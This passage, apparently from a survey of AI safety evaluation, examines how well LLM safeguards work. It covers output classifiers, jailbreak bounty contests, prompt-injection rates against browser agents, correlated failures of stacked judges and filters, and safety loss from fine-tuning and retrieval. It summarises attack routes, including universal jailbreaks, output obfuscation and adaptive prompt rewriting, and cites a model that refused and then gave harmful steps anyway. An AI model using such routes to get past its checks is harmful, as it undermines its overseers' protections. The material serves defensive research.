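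The first classifier reads the user's input, and the second reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, which is a word or a piece of a word, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the application cuts the answer off there. Because the classifier doesn't wait for the complete answer, a chatbot can still show users its answers as the model writes them. Lowering the threshold would stop more attacks but also more harmless answers, so a developer has to decide how many blocked harmless answers to accept.

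For the main comparison, the researchers generated jailbreak prompts for ten questions about chemical weapons, 10,000 in all according to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Some used techniques absent from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help on 86% of the prompts without the classifiers and on 4.4% with them. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from claude.ai, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was too few to rule out chance. They also increased the compute needed to produce answers by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues also tried using a larger model as the filter, instructed rather than specially trained for the task. It stopped fewer attacks than the classifiers, refused more and used more compute.

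These are impressive results, but the 86% needs some care. The researchers had discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer out of a model without safety training, so they began with prompts that were known to work on something. A second comparison used prompts that people had written while trying to break an earlier version of the classifiers. On those, the attack success rates were roughly:

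- 16% for a model without safety training
- 14% for the safety-trained model
- 2% for the safety-trained model with the input classifier
- 0.5% for the safety-trained model with both classifiers

The success rate against a safety-trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 86% in the first test and 14% in the second. The tests also differed in subject, in the version of the model and in how much detail counted as harmful. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low rate in the second test to attackers often changing the meaning of the question to get it past the classifiers. Even without any safeguards, the answer to such a question might contain little that was dangerous. An attack success rate for "the model alone" therefore depends on the prompts at least as much as on the model. The proportional reduction from adding the classifiers was more stable, at about twentyfold in the first test and nearly thirtyfold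 in the second.

The same list understates the effect of safety training, which lowered the rate only from 16% to 14%. The attackers were working against a model that already had safety training, so they had little reason to persist with prompts that it refused. Any comparison that uses attacks developed against one safeguard will understate that safeguard's effect.

Sharma and colleagues also had people attack the earlier version. They invited 405 participants, of whom 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. No single jailbreak obtained answers to all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's answer to count. However, the earlier version refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, which would be unacceptable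 in a product. The later version, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, was tested on the generated prompts but not by these participants. The paper's abstract gives both the 3,000 hours and the 0.38% increase, which readers could mistake for measurements of the same system.

One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in the software around the classifiers. The software kept sending users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had raised an alarm. The classifier had worked correctly, so testing it alone would have missed the error.

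It is harder to say how much a lower success rate reduces actual harm. Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model in which making a weapon takes N steps and the attacker needs help with each. They assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at any step, based on the best result of any participant. If the attacker needed a detailed answer every time and the steps were independent, the chance of getting through ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Their own version gives the attacker slightly better odds because it allows for partial answers, and they present it only as an illustration. The low figure depends mostly on the assumption of independence, which a universal jailbreak would violate because the same method would work at every step. The attacker's odds would also improve if he rephrased questions that failed or already knew some of the answers.

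### What the next generation costs

Anthropic continued to attack its own classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that got around the 2025 design, reconstruction attacks and output obfuscation. Both tend to make the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, and 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive a worse answer than the model could have given. Cunningham and colleagues find this only somewhat reassuring, because the loss varies so much between attacks that someone will probably find one that weakens the model less.

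The researchers made three changes. The 2025 output classifier saw the answer without the request, so they replaced the pair of classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. They then added a first classifier that uses less compute and selects which exchanges the exchange classifier should check. Because an alarm from the first classifier triggers this second check instead of a refusal, it can raise false alarms fairly often.

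The last change was to replace the cheap classifier with a linear probe. A probe reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes anyway while writing, and takes a weighted sum of them as its score. The cost is tiny. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the final design, the probe follows every exchange and passes on about 5.5% of them. For those, the system combines the two scores:

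final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The next table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets the guarded model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
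|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final design would add roughly 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4, whereas the 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of the model they guarded. With this design, builders would have much less reason to leave out filters because of the expense, although only someone with access to a model's activations can install the probe.

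Refusals fell by less than the 87% in Anthropic's summary, which compares 0.38% with 0.05%. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals measured in 5,000 conversations in the earlier paper, and it could have been due to chance. When Cunningham and colleagues reran the older design under the new study's conditions, it refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final design refuses slightly more than the two before it. The 0.073% and 0.05% rates are both very low, but they are shares of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with chemistry or biology. Sharma and colleagues noted in 2025 that the extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, so a chemistry student may notice more refusals than the average user.

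The counts are too small to rank the designs' robustness with confidence. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four serious vulnerabilities on average. If the attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. They were not really independent, since one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea. The designs also guarded different models (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5), and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards over the course of the testing. They argue that the choice of model matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection. That is plausible given the 2025 results, but it makes this a comparison between safeguards, not a test of one model with and without them.

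### Safeguards on and off in system cards

Developers have begun to publish comparisons of this kind in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The clearest recent examples concern prompt injection against agents. Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports tests of the model as a browser agent, which reads web pages and acts on them. When the model reasoned before acting, 31.5% of individual attempts succeeded with the safeguards off and 0.5% with them on, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*.

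The card gives results without safeguards for several models, so readers can separate the effect of training from the effect of the safeguards. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview, which was not on sale when the card came out. The models themselves were getting harder to hijack. But switching on the safeguards for Opus 4.8 reduced attack success more than replacing it with Mythos Preview without safeguards would have.

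According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate for browser agents using Claude Opus 5 had reached zero by July, in 129 test scenarios. This result needs to be reported with the configuration tested, because the zero alone doesn't show whether the model or the safeguards stopped the attacks. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, 129 failures in a row would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, by the same calculation that gives 1% for 300 failures.

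A safeguard's effect can look quite different when the attacker can keep trying. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a system with a graphical interface, where the model uses windows and buttons. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, VentureBeat reported, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 4.8, a different model tested in a different setting. But a safeguard that lets a persistent attacker succeed more than half the time offers limited protection, even if it stops most first attempts. The setting mattered more than the safeguards did, since the same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any safeguards.

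If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost always succeed. Attackers with 200 attempts succeeded in only 78.6% of cases, which implies that they failed in roughly a fifth of cases whatever they tried, but succeeded easily in others. The 0.5% rate per attempt for Opus 4.8 is ambiguous for the same reason. If the chances were independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. If the successes all came from a few weak scenarios, extra attempts would help much less. Readers can't tell which is true when a developer publishes only the rate per attempt.

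Other cards are harder to compare. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection in a single section on known attacks and reports a robustness score where higher is better. For cybersecurity, Anthropic tested Opus 4.8's abilities without safeguards. Those results are appropriate for estimating what the model could do if its safeguards failed, but they are a poor guide to what a customer can do with it.

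Some drawbacks of safeguards also show up in tests that weren't designed to measure them. In *Claude Opus 5*, his review of that model's card, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points to the FrontierBench benchmark, where the share of tasks that set off safety classifiers fell from 42% to 5%. He thinks so large a drop is worth a small loss of protection. A security engineer whose legitimate work resembles those tasks would presumably agree. A false-refusal rate averaged over all users would hardly reflect her difficulties or those of the chemistry student.

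### Attackers who choose their attacks

All these comparisons measure an average. The experimenter runs a set of attacks with safeguards off and on, and reports how far the success rate fell for that set. But an attacker needs only one attack that works, which he can then reuse. A filter that stops 95.6% of the attacks in a set lets 4.4% through, and in principle that remainder could include a technique that works every time. Sharma and colleagues checked for this and found that none of the text transformations in their prompts obtained answers to all ten questions, but their check covers only the techniques on their list.

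In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online behind new safety classifiers and invited the public to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past at least the first question, and together they put in about 3,700 hours over more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question.

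The classifiers had failed on 4.4% of the generated prompts, and nobody could have predicted either the five days or the jailbreak from that figure. The two results are consistent, because the classifiers stopped nearly everything in a large collection of attacks but also had a flaw that one determined participant could find in a week. Similarly, participants in Anthropic's reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier design of 2026, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

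The time it takes to find an attack may therefore be a better measure against an adaptive attacker than the share of attacks that succeed. Cunningham and colleagues also report this time. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks against the 2025 design, which by their own account took an average of 27 hours each. Against the exchange classifier, attackers found one, after 100 hours. These figures are rough because there are so few cases, but they indicate how much work a motivated person must do to find a working attack, which a fixed list of attacks cannot show.

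Even a contest with real people differs from a product in use. In Anthropic's demonstration, a program immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count. Someone trying to make a weapon would not have that feedback and could test an answer only by following it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that every participant faced the same ones. In a product, it could have watched for accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers, investigated those accounts and updated the classifiers, perhaps before the sixth day.

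## Whether stacked safeguards fail together

None of the classifiers in these experiments stopped every attacker, so developers usually stack several safeguards and hope that one will catch what another misses. If two filters each miss one attack in ten for unrelated reasons, their miss rates multiply, and only one attack in a hundred gets past both.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much stacked safeguards depend on failing for unrelated reasons. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If they all fail in exactly the same cases, they will fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them will add no protection. Real stacks lie somewhere in between, but until recently hardly anyone had measured where. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic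 AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much a layer helps.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose two safeguards check the same input. One misses a share p₁ of attacks and the other a share p₂. The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the share of attacks both safeguards would miss if their misses were uncorrelated, and ρ is the correlation between those misses. It is zero if a miss by one safeguard has no bearing on whether the other misses too, and positive if they tend to miss the same attacks. For two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks, the square root is 9%. A correlation of 0.5 therefore adds 4.5 percentage points, so the pair misses 5.5% of attacks instead of 1%.

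Stacking filters also blocks more harmless requests, because a request gets through only if every filter passes it. Two filters that each block 5% of harmless requests will together block 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% if they are independent. Correlation helps here, since filters that block the same harmless requests block fewer in total.

| Correlation | Attacks that both miss (10% each) | Harmless requests that at least one blocks (5% each) |
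|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9.75% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% |

Two filters' mistakes may be correlated to different degrees on attacks and on harmless requests. For example, they could miss the same attacks but block different harmless requests, in which case adding the second filter would block more harmless requests without stopping more attacks.

A low correlation doesn't always mean that a second safeguard helps, either. Suppose one safeguard misses 1% of attacks and the other misses 20%, including everything the better one misses. The weaker safeguard then adds nothing, yet the correlation ρ is only 0.20, because the better one catches most of the attacks that the weaker one misses. When miss rates differ this much, ρ cannot come close to 1.

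The same kind of multiplication helps an attacker who can keep trying. A 1% chance of success per attempt becomes 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% over 100 independent attempts. The chance is much lower if the successes all come from a few weak spots, as with the browser agents, so correlation between attempts helps the defender, unlike correlation between layers.

### Judges and rules

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured joint failure among safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before the application carries them out. The test set contained 560 actions that a safeguard ought to block. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that each search an action's text for a pattern. The other four were language models acting as judges, three Claude models and GPT-5.5.

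Two of the Claude judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. That implies a correlation of about 0.43, so the 0.5 in the example above is plausible. Pairing a judge with the rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than the judge did, but only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

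Using judges from different companies did little to reduce the overlap in what they missed. Yang also tested a DeepSeek model, and its misses overlapped with those of the Claude and GPT judges about as much as the Claude judges' misses overlapped with one another.

Judges can fail together without sharing any particular flaw, because some attacks are harder to spot than others. Suppose one attack in ten is hard, each judge misses 82% of the hard attacks and 2% of the rest, and the judges are otherwise independent. Each judge misses 10% of attacks overall, but both miss 6.8%, nearly seven times the 1% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates. Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty can produce the same effect in programs written by separate teams. In Yang's data, difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how Yang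 measured it. That range is too wide to tell whether the judges also share a blind spot.

A safeguard's own miss rate was a poor guide to what it adds to other safeguards. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions referred to a human as misses. But a builder who already ran the original rules and any three of the four judges would have gained nothing from the pack, because those judges would have stopped every additional action it stopped.

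These results favour mixing rules with judges, but nobody was trying to evade the rules in these tests. An attacker who knew the patterns could write an action that matched none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud accounts, databases and software supply chains, which they weren't written to cover. At that rate, rules would let through about half of what a judge misses, even if the two fail independently. On another research team's collection of risky shell commands, the share missed by both rules and judges was about halfway between what independence and complete overlap would produce. Yang therefore claims only to have detected no correlation between rules and judges in the main data, not to have shown that they are independent.

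### Attacks on a whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use an attacker who knew the safeguards. They put seven around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training, and repeated the work on Llama-2-7B, which refuses far more readily. The seven were:

- a filter for text that a language model finds improbable
- a statistical check for strange strings of characters
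- a guard model
- two probes that read the model's activations at different depths
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- an "aggregator", which runs the model on several slightly garbled copies of the prompt and goes with the majority response

The attacker was an automated search that kept revising its prompts for 100 harmful requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed call these requests behaviours because the attacker can word each one in many ways.

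People tend to confuse three measures of whether stacked safeguards fail together. In the same-behaviour comparison, the attacker prepares a separate prompt for each of two safeguards, and the experimenter checks whether the same behaviours succeed against both. In the same-input comparison, both safeguards receive an identical prompt, as they would in a product. In the test of the assembled stack, the attacker works against all the safeguards at once.

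Two safeguards can both fail on the same behaviour without failing on the same prompt. For example, a prompt has to be fluent to get past a filter for improbable text, but fluency doesn't hide its meaning from a guard model. Even results for identical prompts don't show how the combined safeguards will perform, because a layer such as the system prompt changes what the model writes and therefore what any later layer has to judge.

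In the same-behaviour comparison, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ran from 0.49 to 0.65, leaving out the guard model. Most of this apparent shared weakness came from the behaviours themselves, some of which are easy to get out of this model and some hard. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack several times against the model with no safeguards, and the results of those runs had an average correlation of 0.620 with one another. The most correlated pair of safeguards exceeded this by only 0.026, while the three estimates behind the average differed by up to 0.094. No pair of safeguards could therefore be distinguished from two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model. The safeguards are not necessarily independent, but the experiment gives no basis for attributing their joint failures to any particular combination of mechanisms.

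The formula for two layers needs the correlation between two safeguards that receive the same prompt. The 0.620 figure doesn't fit because it compares two runs that used different prompts and no safeguards. It is relevant to repeated attempts, though. Each run succeeded on about 74% of behaviours. If the runs were independent, another run would also succeed on about 74% of the behaviours where an earlier one failed, but at a correlation of 0.620 it would succeed on only about 28% of them.

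The same-input comparison produced a correlation of exactly 1 between the filter for improbable text and one of the probes. Neither had blocked any of the 800 prompts, so in both cases the user got whatever the model wrote. The correlation is therefore not meaningful evidence that the two safeguards fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend also scoring the unprotected model on the same prompts, which shows whether a safeguard has any effect.

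The guard model cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. The aggregator reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried another attack, in which a language model reads the target's replies and rewrites its own prompt. This attack tested only a thirtieth as many prompts, yet it succeeded against the guarded model 19% of the time.

The guard model, which had looked nearly perfect, contributed almost nothing against the rewriting attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of these attempts still failed with the guard model in place. But 78% failed against the model with no safeguards.

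When the attacker worked against all seven safeguards at once, 2% of attempts succeeded. The rate against the guard model alone was 3%, too close to show whether the other six helped, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the stack without the guard model. When the remaining six were tested separately, 47% of behaviours got past every one of them, but when they were stacked, the attack success rate was 57%. The best of the six alone had a rate of 65%, so the other five did help, but less than half as much as expected from the separate tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

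Simply multiplying the six separate success rates would have been much further off, giving about 14%. Each rate already reflects the attempts that fail because of the model itself, so multiplying them counts the model's own resistance six times. The formula needs each safeguard's miss rate, which is different from the attack success rate for a model plus a filter.

The stack also refused more harmless requests than its safeguards did when tested separately. Of 100 harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards on its own. If the safeguards' refusals had been independent of each other, the expected total would have been 81. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. The refusal-encouraging system prompt and the aggregator both change how the model responds, and together they produced refusals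 that neither caused alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398.

A product built like this would be useless, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial stacks. Most of the safeguards were too weak to matter, both models are old, and the tests did not cover prompt injection or long conversations. The gap between separate tests and the assembled stack also appeared on Llama-2, where attacks succeeded on 6.3% of behaviours against a prediction of 1.3%, again without the guard model. The method works less well for better safeguards, because the correlation between failures cannot be estimated when there are hardly any.

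### The model's own refusals are a layer

Estimates of how often stacked safeguards fail together should also account for the model's safety training. A filter prevents no harm by blocking a request that the model would have refused, so its average score on harmful prompts is informative only if it does equally well on the ones the model would answer.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested whether stacked safeguards fail together. Karne took 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks, each in three versions that asked for the same thing but differed in how explicit they were. Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and counted a version as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the most explicit versions and 340 of the least explicit. Human annotators judged nearly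 all the answers they checked to be usable for the original purpose.

Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests: four guard models and three detectors that read Gemma's activations. Each used a threshold at which it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. Among the least explicit versions of the requests, every monitor flagged a larger share of those Gemma refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4.

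The guard model Qwen3Guard, for example, flagged 40% of the least explicit requests and missed the other 60%. Gemma answered 52.6% of the same requests. If their failures were independent, 52.6% × 60% = 32% of requests would get past both. But Qwen3Guard flagged 55% of the requests that Gemma refused and only 26% of those it answered, so 52.6% × 74% = 39% got past both. In the formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between the two layers.

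For one of the activation probes, the same calculation gives 41% instead of 29%. The overlap affects the leak, but the wording of the requests affects it far more. On the most explicit versions, Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of requests, and the leak was 3 of 647 requests, or about 0.5%. A builder who tested only with bluntly worded requests would conclude that this combination let almost nothing through.

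Karne's explanation is that both the model and the guard treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. In both, an internal measure of how harmful the request seems falls as the wording becomes less explicit. Karne also pushed Qwen3Guard's activations in the direction that distinguishes explicit from less explicit wording, without changing the text. This raised the share of answered requests that the guard flagged from 26% to 100%. Karne presents this result as consistent with the explanation, not as proof of it.

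The paper's claim that stacking monitors barely helps needs qualifying. Karne looked at the 344 requests that Gemma refused in their most explicit form but answered in a less explicit one. The best single monitor missed 153 of them. The best pair missed 108, but it also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and the single monitor missed only 116 when Karne let it flag that many. When the pair as a whole could flag at most 1% of harmless prompts, no pair that blocked a request whenever either monitor raised an alarm beat the best single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' scores beat it for only one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133.

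Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than independence predicts, but never by more than 23. At the 1% limit, the best pair that blocked on either alarm missed 163 requests. Full independence would have reduced that only to 149, which is hardly better than 153. The stricter thresholds that pairing required were a bigger obstacle than correlation between the monitors. To keep the pair's false alarms within 1%, each monitor needed a stricter threshold than it would have had alone, so it missed more requests.

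Karne's monitors also read only the request. A less explicit request can still draw an explicit answer, which an output filter has a chance to recognise. This may partly explain why Cunningham and colleagues got better results from a mixed pair. They used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get help with weapons from a Claude model. The errors of a probe on the model's activations and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a small classifier also worked better than a combination of classifiers that needed more compute. Both studies used probes, so using one evidently doesn't guarantee that safeguards will fail differently. What the probe reads, and what its developer trained it on, may matter as much.

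Retraining worked better than stacking in Karne's experiment. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests in all three versions and tested it on the rest, still allowing it to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The retrained guard caught 98% of the answered harmful requests, up from 24%. But it had learned to treat less explicit wording as a sign of harm, and it now flagged 16% of harmless requests worded less explicitly. Adding harmless requests in all three versions to the training data reduced this to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the answered harmful requests.

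Even then, the retrained guard flagged 9.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 0.4% before, because many of them contain words such as "kill" used innocently. A further round of changes roughly halved that figure. Karne retrained Llama Guard 3 the same way, with similar gains but a larger rise in safe XSTest prompts wrongly flagged. All the requests were single messages in English, and nobody attacked the guards after retraining, so the 89% may not hold against an attacker who adapts to them.

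### Layers that are likely to fail differently

Correlated layers can still be worth having. As Alotaibi and Ahmed note, another safeguard reduces successful attacks whenever it blocks anything the existing ones let through. In the example with two 10% miss rates and a correlation of 0.5, the added safeguard catches 45% of what the other misses. Yang's two Claude judges together missed half as many dangerous actions as either did alone. Halving the misses is far less than the tenfold reduction that multiplying the two 10% miss rates would predict, but many builders would welcome it. They have to weigh it against the extra computing and refused requests, and compare it with the simpler option of loosening the threshold on a single filter.

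Still, the same money may buy more protection if it is spent on a safeguard that works differently. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others to one that fails less often but in the same circumstances. Yang's figures support this argument. The rules had a higher miss rate than the judge, but pairing the judge with the rules worked better than pairing it with another judge.

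In applications with tools, permissions are a promising candidate for a safeguard that fails independently of filters. Yang mentions several designs, including Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use and the arguments it may give them, and FIDES, which tracks where data came from and applies fixed rules to what the agent may do with it. The rule that limits the mail assistant to addresses on the supplier list could fail because a thief has taken over a supplier's mailbox or because the builder made the list too broad, but neither has much to do with why a guard model misreads an email. It is therefore reasonable to expect permissions to fail independently of filters, but Yang did not test such designs. Permissions also offer no protection when the harm is in the text of an answer and the agent takes no action.

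Account review can help with harmful text, and it should mostly fail for different reasons than other safeguards do, such as when an attacker spreads the work over many accounts or gets what he needs before anyone looks. But if the company reviews only the accounts that a guard model has flagged, its analysts will never see the attackers the guard model missed.

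## Experiments in which building the application weakens the model's safety

Apart from safeguards, most changes builders make are meant to make a product useful. A law firm might train a model further on its own contracts, connect it to a document store, write a system prompt and give it tools for filing papers. Each of these can weaken the effect of safety training, even if nobody intends it and none of the added material is harmful. Researchers have mostly studied such changes one at a time, by giving a model harmful requests with and without the change.

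### Training the model further on harmless data

Fine-tuning means training a finished model on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it write in a company's house style. This changes the model's weights, which also store the results of safety training. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the examples are innocuous. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat gave more harmful responses on average after fine-tuning on general-purpose questions and answers. Lyu and colleagues later found that training Llama-2-7b-Chat on school maths problems also made it less safe.

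Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how stable the effect is. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two public sets of ordinary questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, each with 14,624 pairs and no questions about safety. They ran each combination five times with different random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training. They then gave the models 440 unsafe instructions from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and another model judged how many they fulfilled.

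Fine-tuning substantially raised the share of fulfilled instructions in every case, but by varying amounts. After four passes through Dolly with the same settings, one Llama model fulfilled 73% of the instructions and another fulfilled 82%. Some of this difference comes from randomness in the replies, since even a single fine-tuned model scored differently when the researchers reran the benchmark. A builder who tries a remedy once and sees the score improve by five points therefore can't tell whether the remedy worked.

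The score also doesn't measure how harmful an answer is. When asked for political insults to use at a family dinner, the fine-tuned Llama model replied with a mild remark about the economy, and the judge counted this as fulfilling the request.

To find the cause, the researchers kept the questions but replaced the human answers with ones the Llama model had written. Fine-tuning on these weakened the model's safety far less, so the new content appears to matter more than the training process. This isn't much of a solution, because builders fine-tune a model to teach it something new.

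The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its download links lead to files without the "Instruct" label that Meta and Mistral put on their instruction-trained versions. If the researchers used those files, the models had little safety training to lose, and part of the rise may have come from learning to follow instructions. The earlier results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat don't have this problem. The differences between seeds are a reason for caution whichever files the researchers used.

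GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, fulfilled fewer unsafe instructions after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. A safety evaluation appeared in OpenAI's log, but outsiders can't tell whether the company changed the training or filtered the answers. OpenAI also flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten benchmark questions on that subject, and the researchers finished the experiment without those questions.

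### Adding documents

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and gives the model the results along with the user's question. RAG reduces invented answers, so builders might expect it to make a model safer, at least if the documents are trustworthy.

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions. For each question, a keyword search picked five paragraphs from English Wikipedia. The models answered with and without these paragraphs, and a guard model judged whether the answers were safe. Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the risk categories they fell into increased from seven of sixteen to all sixteen.

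Unsafe documents explain little of this. Two models checked the paragraphs for harmful answers and found them in only 5.3% of the sets. Llama-3-8B gave an unsafe answer 31.5% of the time with those sets and 7.9% of the time with the safe ones, which together make up its overall rate:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%

Even if the builder could remove every unsafe document, the rate would fall only to about 7.9%, still far above 0.3%.

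An and colleagues read a sample of these cases and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use. For example, given a document about police who track vehicles by GPS, it gave advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous knowledge of its own, despite the prompt's instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to the task of summarising sources. Their comparison can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the documents, because they also changed the prompt's instruction when they added documents.

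*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) controlled the documents more closely. It tested five open-weight models under four conditions, using 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No documents | Documents with the answer | Documents on the topic, without the answer | Random harmless documents |
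|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

A correct answer isn't always harmful, so three guard models also checked the responses for harm. All five models gave harmful responses most often when the documents contained the answer. When the documents covered the topic but lacked the answer, only Qwen gave clearly more harmful responses than it did without documents, though Phi gave slightly more. For example, Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when it had no documents, but when given related documents, it said they lacked the information and then listed the steps anyway.

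This is weaker evidence that safe documents make safe models unsafe. The two studies used different models and judges, and the difference in their questions may matter too. An and colleagues asked for things like general instructions for writing malware, which a model may already know. Many of the later study's questions are about a detail in a particular article, so a model without that article may have nothing harmful to add.

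The low figures for random documents don't show that the models had become more cautious. Asked about a method of causing fatal car accidents, Phi refused on safety grounds when it had no documents, but when given random ones it replied only that they were about gardening. That kind of refusal would disappear as soon as someone added a relevant article to the collection.

Retrieval made one attack less effective. An and colleagues used an automated search to find strings of text that made Llama-3-8B answer questions it had refused. Most of these strings stopped working when the application added documents to the prompt. Strings tuned to a particular set of documents did better, but adding a string to the question changed which documents the application retrieved. A RAG application can therefore be more vulnerable than its model to plain harmful questions but less vulnerable to jailbreak strings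 found by attacking the model alone.

Neither study tested a remedy. An and colleagues recommend safety training that includes tasks with documents, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser suggest using their benchmark to compare filters at different points in the application.

### Long inputs

Documents also make the input longer, and most safety training uses short requests. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng et al., 2025) paired each of 1,543 web texts, averaging 5,424 words, with an instruction likely to draw an unsafe answer. It tested 16 models with the instruction alone and with the text added. Llama-3.1-8B answered safely in 74.2% of cases without the text and 13.4% with it.

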